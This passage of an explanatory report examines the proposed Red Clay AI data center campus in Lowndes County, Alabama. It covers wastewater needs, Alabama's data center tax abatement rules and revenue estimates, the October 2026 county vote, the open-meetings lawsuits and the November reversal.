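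The $10 million is about $1,000 per county resident, or three cents for every $100 Lambda plans to invest. Residents told Marketplace that some local organizations are refusing the money. A small charity may find it hard to refuse, and opponents worry that accepting a grant could look like support for the project.

### The sewage problem

A conventional septic system has a tank, where solids settle, and a drain field, where the liquid soaks into the soil. Much of the clay in Lowndes absorbs water too slowly for a drain field to work. After rain, sewage can rise into the yard or back up into the house. Some families have no septic system and pipe their sewage into a ditch or the woods.

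The Lowndes County Unincorporated Wastewater Program, which applied for the $500,000 grant, installs systems for low-income homeowners and has a waiting list. Blevins reported that the number of homes it can help will depend on eligibility, the condition of each site and installation costs. Systems engineered for this kind of soil are expensive. If each one cost $25,000, the grant would pay for systems at 20 homes, and the full $1 million would pay for 40. The announcement didn't include a date for the first installation or a plan for the second half of the money.

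Nobody seems to know how many homes need help. When Philip Alston visited for the United Nations in 2017, he found that the state health department had not counted them and had no plan to. The county has roughly 4,000 households. If a quarter of them needed a $25,000 wastewater system, the total would be $25 million, which is less than 0.1% of the campus's cost but 25 times what the project has committed to wastewater.

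Perman Hardy, the county native who distrusts the project's promises, asked Inside Climate News how anyone could bring in a data center "when we still have people who have sewage in their yard". David Berry of Cloverleaf told Marketplace that taxes from the campus could pay for the water and wastewater systems people deserve. The projected taxes are large enough to cover this, but the commission would have to choose to spend the money on it, and most of the money would arrive only after the first buildings open, in late 2028 at the earliest.

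Hardy's objection is about whose needs get attention. Households have waited decades for working sewage disposal, and the federal government dropped its settlement with Alabama in 2025, calling the effort "illegal DEI". Meanwhile, utilities and some local officials have worked to bring water and a gigawatt of power to a San Francisco company. Lambda isn't taking septic systems away from anyone, and canceling the campus wouldn't repair any drain fields.

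The campus will also need a way to dispose of its sewage, and ordinary septic systems may not work on the land there. Three hundred employees might produce around 5,000 gallons a day, in addition to any wastewater from the cooling equipment. Protect Lowndes County asked for the disposal plans in its August petition. Lambda could afford a small treatment plant for the campus, and if it built one with extra capacity, nearby homes might be able to connect to it.

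## The tax agreement and what the county would gain or give up

The campus would owe annual property tax on its land, buildings and equipment, and sales tax whenever Lambda bought chips or building materials. In October the county commission agreed to give up a large part of both taxes for 20 years. The second lawsuit puts the loss at more than $2.7 billion. Cloverleaf predicts that local governments would still collect about $2.85 billion, far more than Lowndes could expect from any other taxpayer. Much of that money depends on chips that lose most of their value within a few years.

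### How Alabama taxes a data center

Alabama assesses business property at 20 percent of its market value. The state, the county and the schools then each charge a rate in mills. One mill is a dollar of tax for every $1,000 of assessed value:

tax = market value × 20% × mills ÷ 1,000

If the campus were worth the full $33.1 billion Lambda plans to spend, its assessed value would be $6.62 billion, and each mill would bring in $6.62 million a year. The tax covers equipment as well as land and buildings, and about two-thirds of the cost, or $22 billion, would go to chips, racks and network equipment.

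Alabama's general sales tax is 4 percent, and local governments add their own. A matching use tax applies to goods bought in other states, so Lambda couldn't avoid the tax by ordering its chips elsewhere. The state tax on $22 billion of computing equipment would be $880 million. Lambda would owe the tax again each time it replaced the equipment.

### What a county can give up

Chapter 9B, a 1992 state law, lets counties abate some taxes for qualifying companies but protects money for schools. The limits below come from the Alabama Department of Revenue's *Chapter 9B Abatements*.

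| Tax | What a county can abate | What the company still pays |
|---|---|---|
| Local property tax | The part not set aside for education | School taxes |
| State property tax | The part not set aside for education, except 1 mill | School taxes and 1 mill |
| Local sales and use tax | The part not set aside for education | School taxes |
| State sales and use tax | Up to 3.25 percentage points of the 4 percent | 0.75 percent |

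In Georgia, by contrast, a watchdog group found that data center tax breaks could cost schools hundreds of millions of dollars (Jacobson, 2026, *Georgia’s building boom for data centers comes with a cost for schools*).

Alabama gives data centers more generous tax abatements than it gives factories. A factory's sales tax abatement normally ends when the factory opens, but a data center's can continue for years afterward. Replacement equipment also qualifies if the operator buys it during the abatement period, according to the Alabama Department of Revenue's *Requirements for Assessing and Granting of Abatement of Noneducational Ad Valorem Taxes* (2018).

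A county can also give up state tax revenue. A factory needs the governor's approval for an abatement of state property tax beyond the tenth year, but a county can grant a data center the whole period itself. Three Lowndes commissioners could therefore give up state taxes for 20 years without the governor's consent, and their constituents would bear only a tiny share of the loss.

The property tax abatement ends if the operator stops using the campus as a data center for six months in a row. If the campus is sold, the new owner gets only the years left on the abatement.

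### The January 2027 deadline

Until the end of 2026, a data center that invests more than $400 million can get a tax abatement of up to 30 years. HB399, which became law on April 17 according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026), shortens the standard maximum to 20 years for abatements that counties grant on or after January 1, 2027. A company can get another ten years by signing a binding agreement to invest in the community. Roads, broadband, school equipment and wastewater systems can count as community investments, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *Alabama Senate sends bill to limit data center tax breaks to governor* (2026).

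The debate in Lowndes was mostly about how long the abatement should last. Commissioner Dickson Farrior wanted to rule out a 30-year abatement, Blevins reported, and Chairman Charlie King Jr. pledged in May to oppose one. The commission settled on 20 years. It could have granted the same term in 2027, so the company gained no extra years by getting approval before the deadline.

Red Clay did gain on state taxes, because the commission acted in October and the company can therefore avoid the changes under the new law. That law requires data centers of 100 MW or more to pay state sales and use tax on their purchases. A March fiscal note from the Alabama Legislature (2026) also forecast more state property tax from some data centers once they were in service. On the first $22 billion of equipment, the difference between the full 4 percent sales and use tax and the 0.75 percent minimum is $715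 million, or about half that if the agreement abates only half of the tax.

The deadline makes the pending lawsuits a greater risk for Lambda. If a judge voids the October approval, a new abatement in 2027 would probably fall under the new law, even if the commission approved identical terms. The governor might be able to soften the law's effect, because a companion bill included a waiver for economically struggling counties. But Senator Tommy Tuberville, whom Everett described in October as the favorite to become governor, has promised to end tax breaks for data centers.

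### The 20-year terms

Four days before the vote, Adrian Johnson, the judge who lives beside the site, told a public meeting that the company wanted 50 percent of its property taxes and 50 percent of its sales taxes on construction and equipment abated for 20 years, Everett reported. Johnson said "all" property taxes, but a county can't abate school taxes, so the 50 percent can apply only to the other property taxes.

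It isn't clear how the county would abate half the taxes. The state's standard contract, the Alabama Department of Revenue's *Tax Abatement Agreement* (2026), has boxes for abating all the eligible taxes but none for a percentage. Lowndes may have changed the form, or it may have abated everything and required the company to pay half back under the development agreement. The second method would be riskier for the county, because a government can usually place a lien on property for unpaid taxes but may have to sue to collect money owed under a contract.

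Everett wrote that the abatement lasts until 2046, 20 years after the vote. The property tax part could run until late 2048 if the first buildings open in late 2028, because Alabama generally starts the abatement period when a project goes into service or on a date in the agreement.

In the standard contract, the company gives "good faith projections" of its investment, jobs and payroll. The county must end the agreement if the company breaks its terms or has misrepresented important facts, but not if an honest forecast turns out wrong. If Red Clay employed 100 people instead of 225, the company could probably keep its tax abatement unless Lowndes had added a job requirement.

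The contract must also include an estimate of the taxes abated. The company has until January 11, 2027, 90 days after the October 13 meeting, to file a copy of the contract with the Department of Revenue. The estimate would be better evidence of what the public is giving up than any figure in the debate so far.

### Why the estimates of lost revenue differ

| Estimate | Who gave it | Date (2026) | Taxes included |
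|---|---|---|---|
| About $2 billion | Unnamed people with knowledge of the talks | October 1 | Not specified |
| $2.4 billion | Johnson, speaking as a resident | October 9 | Half of property, construction and sales taxes |
| More than $2.7 billion | The second lawsuit | November 3 | Local and state taxes |

The $2 billion figure is the least reliable, because it dates from before Cloverleaf made a formal request. Everett used it to calculate that the tax break was worth more than $213,000 for every county resident. The lawsuit's figure came after the vote and explicitly includes state taxes, so it is the best of the three estimates of the total cost to the public.

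It's too high as an estimate of what Lowndes would lose. Cloverleaf projects $124 million a year in local taxes, of which $70 million would go to schools. The remaining $54 million is what the county and any other local bodies would collect. If the agreement abates half of those taxes, they would also give up $54 million a year:

$54 million × 20 years = about $1.1 billion

Most of the $2.7 billion cited in the lawsuit would then be state money. That is plausible if Lambda keeps replacing its chips. At half the state sales tax rate, a loss of $1.5 billion would require about $75 billion in purchases, roughly the cost of the campus plus two more sets of computing equipment.

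Johnson described the $2.4 billion as revenue owed to the county's citizens. He may have assumed that a 50 percent abatement gives up as much as local governments would collect. At $124 million a year, that comes to $2.48 billion over 20 years. But more than half of the $124 million comes from school taxes, which the county can't abate.

### Checking the promised revenue

Cloverleaf's local total doesn't match its own average. The company projects $2.85 billion over 20 years, but 20 years at $124 million comes to only $2.48 billion. It would take 23 years:

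$2.85 billion ÷ $124 million = 23 years

Everett reported that the economic development commission gives a similar total, $2.8 billion through 2049, including $1.6 billion for schools. Both projections probably cover the 23 years from 2027, when construction begins, through 2049, because $70 million a year over that period also comes to $1.6 billion. If the $124 million average includes early years with little to tax, revenue would have to exceed that amount in many later years. Cloverleaf also projects about $25 million a year for the state, which brings the annual total to the $149 million that its chief executive has cited.

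A smaller Alabama project suggests that the local total is reasonable for a $33.1 billion campus. Applied Digital's $3.2 billion data center in Tuscaloosa County should pay $270 million over 20 years and generate $131.5 million for schools, according to Everett (2026), *Tuscaloosa County lands $3.2 billion data center*. If the $270 million covers the same kinds of payments, it comes to $84 million per billion dollars invested, compared with $85 million in Red Clay's projection.

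The two projections may share weaknesses, though, since neither data center has a record of paying these taxes. Red Clay's projection also depends on Lambda spending the full amount. If Lambda invested only the $16 billion that Cloverleaf has promised to make reasonable efforts to reach, local revenue would be about half of what Red Clay projects.

OpenAI would pay much less for its 3.2 GW campus in Effingham County, Georgia, relative to the campus's size. It agreed to make fixed payments in place of ordinary property taxes. They start at $6 million in 2027 and reach $66 million in 2032, including $39 million for schools, according to Jarrett (2026), *Georgia County Official Says Data Center Will Cut Property Taxes*. Lowndes expects almost twice as much from a campus less than half the size. Either Alabama's rules would get Lowndes a much better deal or its projection is too high. One advantage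 for Effingham's schools is that they know how much they should receive each year, while revenue in Lowndes would change with the value of the campus.

### How aging chips shrink the tax base

Buildings can keep much of their value for decades, but AI chips can't. Suppose computing equipment loses a fifth of its original price each year until it reaches a fifth of that price, while the other $11 billion of the campus holds its value. If Lambda installed all its chips at once and never replaced them, the taxable value would fall by more than half:

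| Year | Computing equipment | Whole campus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $22.0 billion | $33.0 billion |
| 2 | $17.6 billion | $28.6 billion |
| 3 | $13.2 billion | $24.2 billion |
| 4 | $8.8 billion | $19.8 billion |
| 5 and later | $4.4 billion | $15.4 billion |

If Lambda instead replaced a fifth of its equipment every year, the campus would still be worth about $24 billion. That would cost $4.4 billion a year, which adds up to the announced $33.1 billion every seven or eight years. Lambda might spend that much because customers want new chips. But if demand fell and Lambda kept its old chips running, tax revenue would fall too.

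If the $70 million projected for schools all came from property tax, schools would need about 11 mills on a campus worth $33 billion, 14 or 15 mills at $24 billion and 23 mills at $15 billion. Alabama's constitution requires at least 10 mills for schools, and many rural districts charge little more than that. Sales taxes earmarked for education could supply part of the money, but the projection looks plausible only if Lambda keeps buying new equipment.

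The county may therefore get its largest payments soon after the campus is full. It would be risky to hire permanent staff or borrow on the assumption that payments will stay that high.

### Whether the state would cut its school aid

Cloverleaf says $70 million is roughly nine times current annual school funding. That implies schools now get about $8 million a year, which is probably only their local tax money, since the state pays much of the cost of rural schools.

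New local taxes would reduce some of that state aid. Alabama's main school formula, the Foundation Program, estimates what a basic education costs in each district and subtracts what 10 mills of local property tax would raise. The state pays the difference. On a $24 billion campus, 10 mills would raise $48 million, probably more than the basic cost for a district with somewhat over a thousand pupils. The state could then stop paying formula aid to Lowndes.

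The schools would still be far better off. If formula aid is worth $10,000 per pupil and the district has 1,200 pupils, it would lose $12 million a year in aid, reducing its gross gain of $70 million to $58 million. That is about $48,000 per pupil, several times what American schools usually spend. But the district would depend heavily on one taxpayer. If the campus lost value quickly, state aid might take a year or more to rise in response, leaving schools short of both local taxes and state aid.

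### The cost per job

At the lawsuit's estimate, the abatement is very expensive for each permanent job:

$2.7 billion ÷ 225 jobs = $12 million per job

The tax breaks would cost $12 million per job, or $600,000 a year for 20 years. That annual cost is 15 times the $40,000 salary that Alabama has required of data centers seeking its largest tax breaks. Counting only the $1.1 billion that local governments might give up, the cost would be about $5 million per job. If employment reaches 300, the full cost would fall from $12 million to $9 million per job.

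Any of these figures would make Red Clay a terrible jobs program. But data centers always employ few people for their cost, and supporters mainly want the tax revenue, so it makes more sense to compare what the public gives up with what it collects. With $25 million a year for the state included over the same 23 years, governments would collect about $3.4 billion and give up $2.7 billion. The company would keep 44 cents of each dollar it would otherwise owe.

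Officials in Fulton County, Georgia, gave Microsoft a $75 million tax break on a $1.8 billion data center and expected local governments to collect $198 million, according to AJC's *Data Surge* (2026). The tax break is about 27% of the two amounts combined, though it may not include Georgia's separate sales tax exemption.

### Whether the campus would have come anyway

Alabama can tax timberland and farmland on their value for growing trees and crops, so the site's 800 acres probably now yield no more than a few thousand dollars a year in taxes. Half of the data center's large tax bill would be far more, and Thomas Ellis, chairman of the economic development commission, expects the money to pay for schools and essential services.

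That comparison is fair only if the company would have gone elsewhere without the abatement. Cloverleaf had assembled the land and was seeking 1,500 MW of power months before it asked for a tax break. In May it said publicly that it hadn't requested one. Robert Harris, the commissioner who moved to approve the abatement, said the same month that the county couldn't vote to keep the project out. If he was right that the campus didn't need the commission's consent, he needed some other reason to think it depended on the abatement.

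There is a reasonable case for the tax incentives, because Cloverleaf couldn't build the campus without an operator and Lambda could have chosen another state. Georgia exempts qualifying data centers from state and local sales tax on computer equipment and certain building materials. In 2022 it lowered the requirements for projects in counties with fewer than 50,000 people, according to the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Data Center Sales Tax Exemption Summary* (2023). The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, argued that Alabama would attract less investment if it cut its incentives. State senator Andrew Jones, who sponsored the companion bill to HB399, thought the state could afford to cut them, telling the Senate, "Right now, we are too sweet," according to Alabama Political Reporter.

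The projections show how much the abatement had to matter to be worth its cost. With it, local bodies would get $124 million a year. Without it they would get $178 million, but only if the campus still came:

$124 million ÷ $178 million = 70 percent

Local governments as a whole gain from the abatement only if refusing it would have cut the chance of getting the campus by more than 30 percent. For the county's own budget, the threshold is 50 percent, because the county gives up half of its taxes from the campus. Schools give up nothing, so they gain if the abatement makes the campus even slightly more likely.

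Estimates of how often incentives change where companies locate vary widely. Timothy Bartik, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, estimated in a 2018 review of the evidence that typical incentives change the location decisions of 2 to 25 percent of the companies that receive them. Even 25 percent would be too low to justify the Lowndes abatement. But Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2019 that 90 percent of the data center investment by companies using the state's sales tax exemption would have gone elsewhere without it. Taxes may affect location decisions more for data centers than for most businesses, because their equipment is so expensive and their customers can be anywhere.

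Georgia's auditors credit a sales tax exemption with only part of the state's data center activity. That part included 1,641 jobs in operations and 8,505 in construction, according to the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Data Center Tax Exemption Summary Revised* (2025). The auditors found that the resulting economic growth was much larger than the state revenue forgone, but the state collected only $41.5 million in tax from that activity in the 2025 fiscal year.

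The Virginia and Georgia estimates concern companies' choice of state. A county abatement could also draw a data center away from another Alabama county, in which case the state would give up taxes without gaining a data center. Alabama Political Reporter noted that Alabama doesn't publish what its data center incentives cost or which companies receive them, so it is hard to study how well they work.

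For Lambda, access to power probably matters more than the abatement. The abatement is worth $2.7 billion over 20 years, or $135 million a year, while Lambda's customers would have to pay about $4.4 billion a year just to cover the declining value of its chips. A site that could open a year earlier might therefore be worth more to Lambda than two decades of tax savings. A high-voltage line crosses the Lowndes site, and the developer had already asked for power, so the commission could probably have offered a smaller abatement without losing the campus. But that would have been a real risk, because the commission didn't know which other sites the buyer was considering.

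### The plan to save most of the money

The resolution of support that the commission tabled in late November included a plan for the county's share of the revenue. The first $5 million a year would go into the regular budget, partly in response to the closing of the plastics plant in Burkville. County employees would get raises of 10 to 20 percent. The county would put everything above $5 million into an investment fund until the principal reached $300 million, and it could spend only the investment income, Everett reported. A county team, advised by outside firms, would help plan for growth and infrastructure.

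If the county received all of the $54 million a year that Cloverleaf projects for local purposes other than schools, it could invest $49 million of it each year and build a $300 million fund in about six years. At a 4 percent return, the fund would then earn $12 million a year. If revenue were half as high, building the fund would take nearly 14 years, not counting investment earnings.

Saving most of the money makes sense because the tax base could shrink quickly. A fund could keep paying for services after the chips lost their value or the campus closed. But Everett's account of the plan doesn't cover what the county would do with new revenue once the fund was full, and that revenue could be the larger part of the money. A resolution would also be fairly weak protection, because a later commission could usually repeal it and spend the principal.

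The county would wait for most of the benefit, even though some of its needs are urgent. Wastewater systems for a quarter of the county's households might cost $25 million, about half of what the plan would put into the fund in an average year. The commission could meet this need sooner by paying for septic systems first and starting the fund a year later.

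## The county votes and the lawsuits

The Lowndes County commission voted on the data center's tax abatement and development agreement on October 13, 2026, a week before the meeting where residents had expected to discuss both. It never voted on whether the county should have a data center, because it has no power to stop one.

### What the county can decide

An Alabama county has only the powers the state legislature gives it. Lowndes has no zoning power, so a company needs no land-use approval from the county to build in an unincorporated place like Burkville.

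"The only thing that we do have a vote on is abatements," Commissioner Robert Harris told the television station WSFA in May, Everett reported. That vote still gave the county some leverage, because a company seeking a tax break worth billions will usually accept conditions such as the limits in the development agreement.

In August Harris proposed a resolution supporting a state law that would give the county planning and zoning authority. The commission passed the resolution unanimously, according to Barrett. A week earlier, the Association of County Commissions of Alabama had called for a broad approach to land-use powers. Its director, Sonny Brasfield, warned that letting counties zone only one industry would raise "practical and constitutional concerns".

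Zoning would probably come too late for Red Clay, because the legislature's next regular session doesn't start until March. If a bill passed then, the county would still have to draw up rules and hold hearings, and courts usually protect projects that are well under way when the rules change. Zoning could matter more for the expansion to 1.5 GW or for the next data center.

### From April to August

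In April, before Cloverleaf had asked for a tax abatement, Dickson Farrior, the commission's vice chairman, moved to deny any the company might seek. He had been getting calls and emails about the project, and he told *The Lowndes Signal* that it would affect people's health, property values and quality of life. The motion failed. Yellowhammer News reported that Harris thought the commission should wait for a formal request. Farrior's motion would have had little legal force, since the commission could have reversed it later, but Cloverleaf would have known to expect opposition.

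At the April 28 hearing, Bradfield Evans, who raises cattle near the site, told the commissioners that the project would "destroy the fabric of the community", Black Belt News Network reported. A petition against the campus passed 1,000 signatures in May, in a county of 9,359 people, according to Everett's *John Wahl calls for transparency and local control* (2026). Some of the signers may live elsewhere.

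On May 19, Clifford "Cee" Jackson beat Harris in the Democratic primary, 55 percent to 29.5 percent. Jackson had no opponent in November, so Harris was certain to lose his seat. It is unclear whether the data center decided the race, because the story had broken only a month before and Harris had not yet voted to grant anyone an abatement.

By late summer, residents were mostly asking for information. Opponents filed a public records request on July 27, and at least 150 people came to the courthouse on August 24 to demand an answer to it. John Urquhart, who lives on 230 acres beside the site, read their petition, which also asked for a website where the county would post updates. The commissioners said they had nothing to share.

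Ryan Anderson, a lawyer with the Southern Environmental Law Center, was reminding the commissioners of their legal duties when Chairman Charlie King Jr. repeatedly banged his gavel to end her speaking time. Farrior got the commission to let her finish. She told Barrett that residents' only source of information was a website run by the developer.

### The October vote

The county commission received Cloverleaf's formal request on Friday, October 9. The economic development commission recommended the agreements the same day, and residents spoke against them at a special meeting of the county commission. Monday was Columbus Day, a state holiday, and the county commission approved the agreements on Tuesday morning, the first working day after the request.

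County Attorney Prince Chestnut opened Tuesday's meeting by warning that time was short because the circuit court needed the room. The commissioners voted unanimously to hold a special meeting about the proposal on October 20. Minutes later, Harris moved to approve both agreements and Fletcher Hayes seconded the motion. Residents tried to speak, but King asked them to let the commission finish its business in the 15 minutes it had left. King, Harris and Hayes voted yes, Farrior and Joseph Barganier voted no, and King adjourned the meeting, Everett reported.

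The October 20 meeting stayed on the calendar, although the commission had already made the decision that residents were supposed to discuss there.

### The arguments for and against approval

The most practical argument for the agreements is that, if Harris is right that Lowndes can't keep a data center out, the county is better off with a contract that limits the campus's effects than with no contract.

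Supporters also see few other ways to pay for schools and services in a poor county that is about to lose a plastics plant. In November the commissioners gave county employees a 5 percent raise, with a minimum of $1 an hour. The plan for spending the data center's taxes would have raised their pay by 10 to 20 percent, according to Everett.

The timing can also be defended. Residents had already told the commissioners their views in April, August and October. Harris had lost his primary but was entitled to vote until his term ended in November. The company also had a legitimate reason to want a decision before less generous state tax rules took effect in January.

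Opponents can reply that residents had almost nothing to comment on. There was no abatement request in April or August. The request was new on October 9, and the operator was still unnamed. The January deadline was 11 weeks away, so waiting until October 20 would have done the company very little harm. If it had waited until mid-November, it would probably have lost the abatement, because Jackson would have had Harris's vote.

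Most objections are to the campus's location and its effects on the neighbors. Urquhart's family put its life savings into land that he thinks the data center will ruin. He told Barrett that he isn't against new technology.

### Reactions outside the county

Before Alabama's November elections, the Democrats at the top of the ticket called for a one-year moratorium on data centers, while Republicans tended to promote them as economic development, Barrett reported.

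John Wahl, the Republican nominee for lieutenant governor, took a position between the two. After the vote in Lowndes, he called for more transparency, stronger local control and rules on where data centers can go, and said tax incentives should never be "a blank check". He did not call for a moratorium or ask the commission to reverse itself. According to Everett, Wahl's campaign valued the abatements at $2.79 billion, citing project documents that were circulating publicly.

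The NAACP also criticized the approval. Advocates said the approval left residents without answers about the campus's impacts, Walter reported in *Tax break for Lowndes County data center draws backlash* (2026). The NAACP has fought data center projects in other states. It sued Elon Musk's xAI over gas turbines in Mississippi that power a data center in Tennessee, alleging that xAI installed them without the required air permits, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Lawyer Links Data Center Fight to Civil Rights Legacy*.

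In June, land-use advocates also sued the city of Hillsboro, Oregon, and its county over tax breaks for data centers, according to Axios' *Oregon backlash to data centers grows* (2026). Hillsboro's 21 data centers, finished or under construction, occupy about 470 acres, compared with the 800 acres planned for Red Clay. Axios described data centers as a stand-in for broader anger about AI.

Nobody seems to have polled Lowndes County. The petitions, the crowded meetings and Jackson's victory point to strong opposition, but people who come to meetings aren't a random sample. A resident who would like better-funded schools has less reason to attend than one who lives beside the site.

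### The two lawsuits

Lowndes residents filed the first suit about a week after the vote, asking a Lowndes County judge to throw out the approval. Less is publicly known about its legal claims than about those in the second suit.

Protect Lowndes County and the Alabama Rivers Alliance filed the second suit on November 3. Most of it relies on the Alabama Open Meetings Act. The plaintiffs allege that the commission misled residents about when and where it would consider the abatement by leading them to expect a meeting on October 20 and then voting a week earlier. They also allege that commissioners discussed the project without using their microphones, so the public couldn't hear them, and that the commission arbitrarily limited comments and cut off opponents of the tax break. They want the judge to invalidate the tax breaks, Walter reported.

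The plaintiffs also allege that the commission broke the state's Open Records Act by failing to release documents about the project. They sued more than three months after the July request. The documents could settle basic questions such as the size of the site, which Walter's report gives as 2,200 acres and other accounts give as 800 or a little over 1,000.

The commission's defense is not yet public. Chestnut, its lawyer, did not respond when Walter asked him about the second suit. Both cases were still pending at the end of November, with no reported rulings. Adrian Johnson of Protect Lowndes County is a local judge, so a colleague assigned to the case might step aside, which would delay it.

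### What it takes to void a vote

Proving that a meeting broke the law isn't enough. The Open Meetings Act, which the legal website Justia reproduces in Justia's *2021 Code of Alabama* (2021), allows a court to invalidate an action only if:

1. the plaintiffs sued within 21 days of the day the action became public;
2. the violation was not a mistake, an oversight or excusable neglect; and
3. invalidating the action would not unduly harm outsiders who relied on it in good faith.

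Even then, the judge may decide to leave the vote in place.

Both suits appear to meet the deadline, though the second was filed on the twenty-first day. The second condition also seems to favor the plaintiffs, because the commissioners had scheduled the October 20 meeting only minutes before they voted and can't easily claim to have forgotten it.

The plaintiffs will have a harder time proving a violation. The Act requires notice of meetings but lets officials take up matters that weren't on the preliminary agenda. It gives the public a right to attend and listen, but no general right to speak. The commission voted in an open meeting in front of the people who objected, and its lawyers can argue that scheduling a second meeting didn't forbid it to act at the first. The plaintiffs have to persuade a judge that the commission's announcements, taken together, deceived the public about when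 it would decide. If they can't, the complaints about microphones and speaking time probably won't be enough to void the vote.

The third condition protects companies such as Cloverleaf and Lambda. Money that Cloverleaf spent on the site before October 13 shouldn't count, because the company can't have relied on a vote that hadn't happened. Lambda announced the campus about two weeks after the first suit and one day after the second, so it could have learned by then that the approval was in dispute. The companies' best argument is probably that they completed their deal because the county had approved the agreements. The argument would be stronger if they signed before the first suit.

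The Alabama Supreme Court applied these rules in 2019 to the board that runs health insurance for the state's education employees. In 2016 the board met privately in the morning and publicly in the afternoon. It voted seven to six to raise premiums and spousal surcharges, according to vLex's *Swindle v. Remington*. The president of the Alabama Education Association sued to undo the increases.

The Act protects a vote at a properly run open meeting even if officials broke the rules earlier. That protection didn't apply here because the court treated the morning and afternoon as one meeting. The court also saw no real evidence that invalidating the vote would unduly harm people who had relied on it, according to Justia's *Swindle et al. v. Remington*.

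The ruling shows that Alabama's highest court will enforce the Act after a close vote with a lot of money at stake. But it is only a partial precedent for Lowndes, because the insurance board had shut the public out of the room. The case took about three years from lawsuit to final decision. On that schedule, the Lowndes abatement could remain in doubt into 2029, after Lambda's first buildings are supposed to open.

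Other plaintiffs have failed. In the 2012 case *Slagle v. Ross*, a trial court dismissed claims against school board members because it found that they hadn't held a "meeting" as the Act defined one. In 2015 the Alabama Legislature tightened the Act with *SB21*, which targeted serial meetings, in which officials settle public business through a chain of small private conversations. The reported claims in Lowndes don't include a serial meeting, but the records the plaintiffs want might show how the October 13 motion came about.

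The Southern Environmental Law Center also lost an open-meetings case in Alabama, which it filed after the Public Service Commission kept an environmental group out of two meetings about Alabama Power's fuel costs. A Montgomery judge ruled against the center in a one-page order, Newsday reported.

In these cases, the trial judge should hold a preliminary hearing within 10 business days of the defendants' first response and issue a final order within 60 days of that hearing, unless everyone agrees to take longer. If the commission responded at the end of November, the order would be due by about the middle of February, shortly before Lambda hopes to start construction.

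The records claim is less of a threat to the project. A judge could order the county to hand over documents, but withholding them wouldn't normally void a vote. The county may also be allowed to withhold some of them, because the records law has many exceptions, according to RCFP, a group that gives journalists legal help.

### The lawsuits over OpenAI's campus in Georgia

OpenAI's planned campus in Effingham County, Georgia, has also drawn two lawsuits over how officials approved it. *Georgia Residents Sue Over OpenAI Data Center* (Krugman, 2026) describes concerns much like those in Lowndes, including public input, environmental harm and the cost of electricity.

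Three residents filed the first suit on September 2. They say the county changed its zoning rules to allow the data center without holding two required hearings, one before the planning board and one before the county commission (Effingham Herald, *Effingham County residents sue over data center zoning change*). They want the court to declare the data center zoning invalid (Lee, *Citizen-led lawsuit challenges zoning for OpenAI Georgia data center*, 2026).

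The second suit, filed on September 21, accuses the county's development authority of unfair secrecy and is more like the Lowndes suit. It asks a judge to void key parts of the deal, according to Lee's *New lawsuit alleges unfair secrecy around Effingham data center* (2026). The Southern Environmental Law Center is involved in this case too. In late October the plaintiffs asked for a ruling without a trial, the Effingham Herald reported. Plaintiffs usually do that when they think the documents already prove their case.

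| Lawsuit | Plaintiffs | Main complaint | What they want to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowndes, October | Residents | The October 13 approval | The approval |
| Lowndes, November 3 | Protect Lowndes County and the Alabama Rivers Alliance | A misleading meeting date and withheld records | The tax breaks |
| Effingham, September 2 | Three residents | Missing zoning hearings | The data center zoning |
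| Effingham, September 21 | Opponents of the campus | Secrecy at the development authority | Key parts of the deal, including the land deal |

The Georgia plaintiffs have a better chance of stopping construction than those in Alabama. Effingham has zoning, so a court could revoke OpenAI's permission to use the land for a data center. Lambda needed no such permission from Lowndes County, so a court there has none to revoke. Georgia law is also tougher on secret meetings. Decisions made at an improperly closed meeting are generally nonbinding, and opponents have 90 days to sue, compared with 21 in Alabama.

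### The November reversal

Jackson, who opposes data centers in rural areas, took office in November. Everett reported that Jackson, Farrior and Barganier outvoted King and Hayes 3–2 twice in the week of November 23.

King moved to approve a resolution reaffirming the county's support for the project. In the first vote, the three commissioners tabled the resolution. This set it aside without rejecting it, so King could try again.

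In the other vote, they removed the economic development commission's funding from the 2026–27 budget. Jackson's motion also directed that money already set aside for that body be returned to the county's general fund. He argued that the body "no longer represents the interest of" the county commission. The vote was a rebuke to the development commission, which had recommended Red Clay and may still be able to continue with money from elsewhere.

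The new majority took no vote on the October agreements.

### Whether the county could cancel the agreements

The commission probably can't cancel the contracts just because its majority has changed. They are with the county, not with the commissioners who voted for them, and the US and Alabama constitutions both restrict government measures that impair contracts. If the commission simply repealed its approval, Cloverleaf could ask a court to make the county honor the abatement, or seek more in damages than a county of this size could pay.

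The argument that one elected body can't bind the next looks weak here. Courts sometimes accept it, but state law specifically allows counties to grant data centers abatements that last for decades, far longer than a commissioner's term.

The commission would be in a much stronger position if nobody had signed the agreements before Jackson arrived. Harris's motion only authorized the county to sign and deliver them, and a government can usually withdraw that kind of permission before a contract exists. But King supports the project and had about a month to sign, so he probably did. The commission could also end the agreements if the company broke their terms, or negotiate changes with Cloverleaf and Lambda.

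The lawsuits may be the new majority's best opportunity to undo the October approval. The commission is the defendant, so three commissioners who dislike the approval can now direct its defense. They could tell their lawyer to admit that the meeting broke the law, or try to settle by voiding the approval. Cloverleaf would almost certainly ask to join the case to protect its contract, and a judge would be unlikely to approve a settlement that took away the company's rights without hearing from it. An admission could still help the plaintiffs, especially if commissioners testified that the early vote was deliberate.

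### What a ruling would mean for the project

If the plaintiffs win, the judge will probably void both agreements, because the commission approved them with one motion. The judge could void only the tax breaks, but the company would then have a strong argument that it had accepted the county's limits in exchange for those breaks.

Cloverleaf or Lambda would need a new approval to get the abatement back. The old majority could probably have protected the agreements by approving them again at a properly run meeting on October 20. It apparently didn't, and it no longer has the votes. Everett says Lowndes qualifies for a waiver from the stricter 2027 state rules, but the waiver is useful only if three commissioners want to grant an abatement.

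Lambda could then offer the county a larger share of the taxes or stricter limits, build without an abatement, or leave. Building without an abatement would bring local governments the most money but could leave neighbors without the agreement's limits.

If the county wins, the agreements stand, though the plaintiffs could appeal. The new commissioners would still decide how strictly to enforce the limits, so they would have some influence while Lambda is building.

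Neither suit automatically stops construction. A judge can issue a temporary order before the final ruling, but the plaintiffs are challenging the county's approval, not the right to build, so the order would most likely suspend the agreements and leave Lambda free to start work.

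## How Lambda could pay for it

The Alabama campus would cost an estimated $33.1 billion, more than twice the $14.5 billion valuation Lambda was discussing with investors in October 2026. Lambda expected a little over $1.5 billion in revenue that year, so the campus would cost about 22 times that amount.

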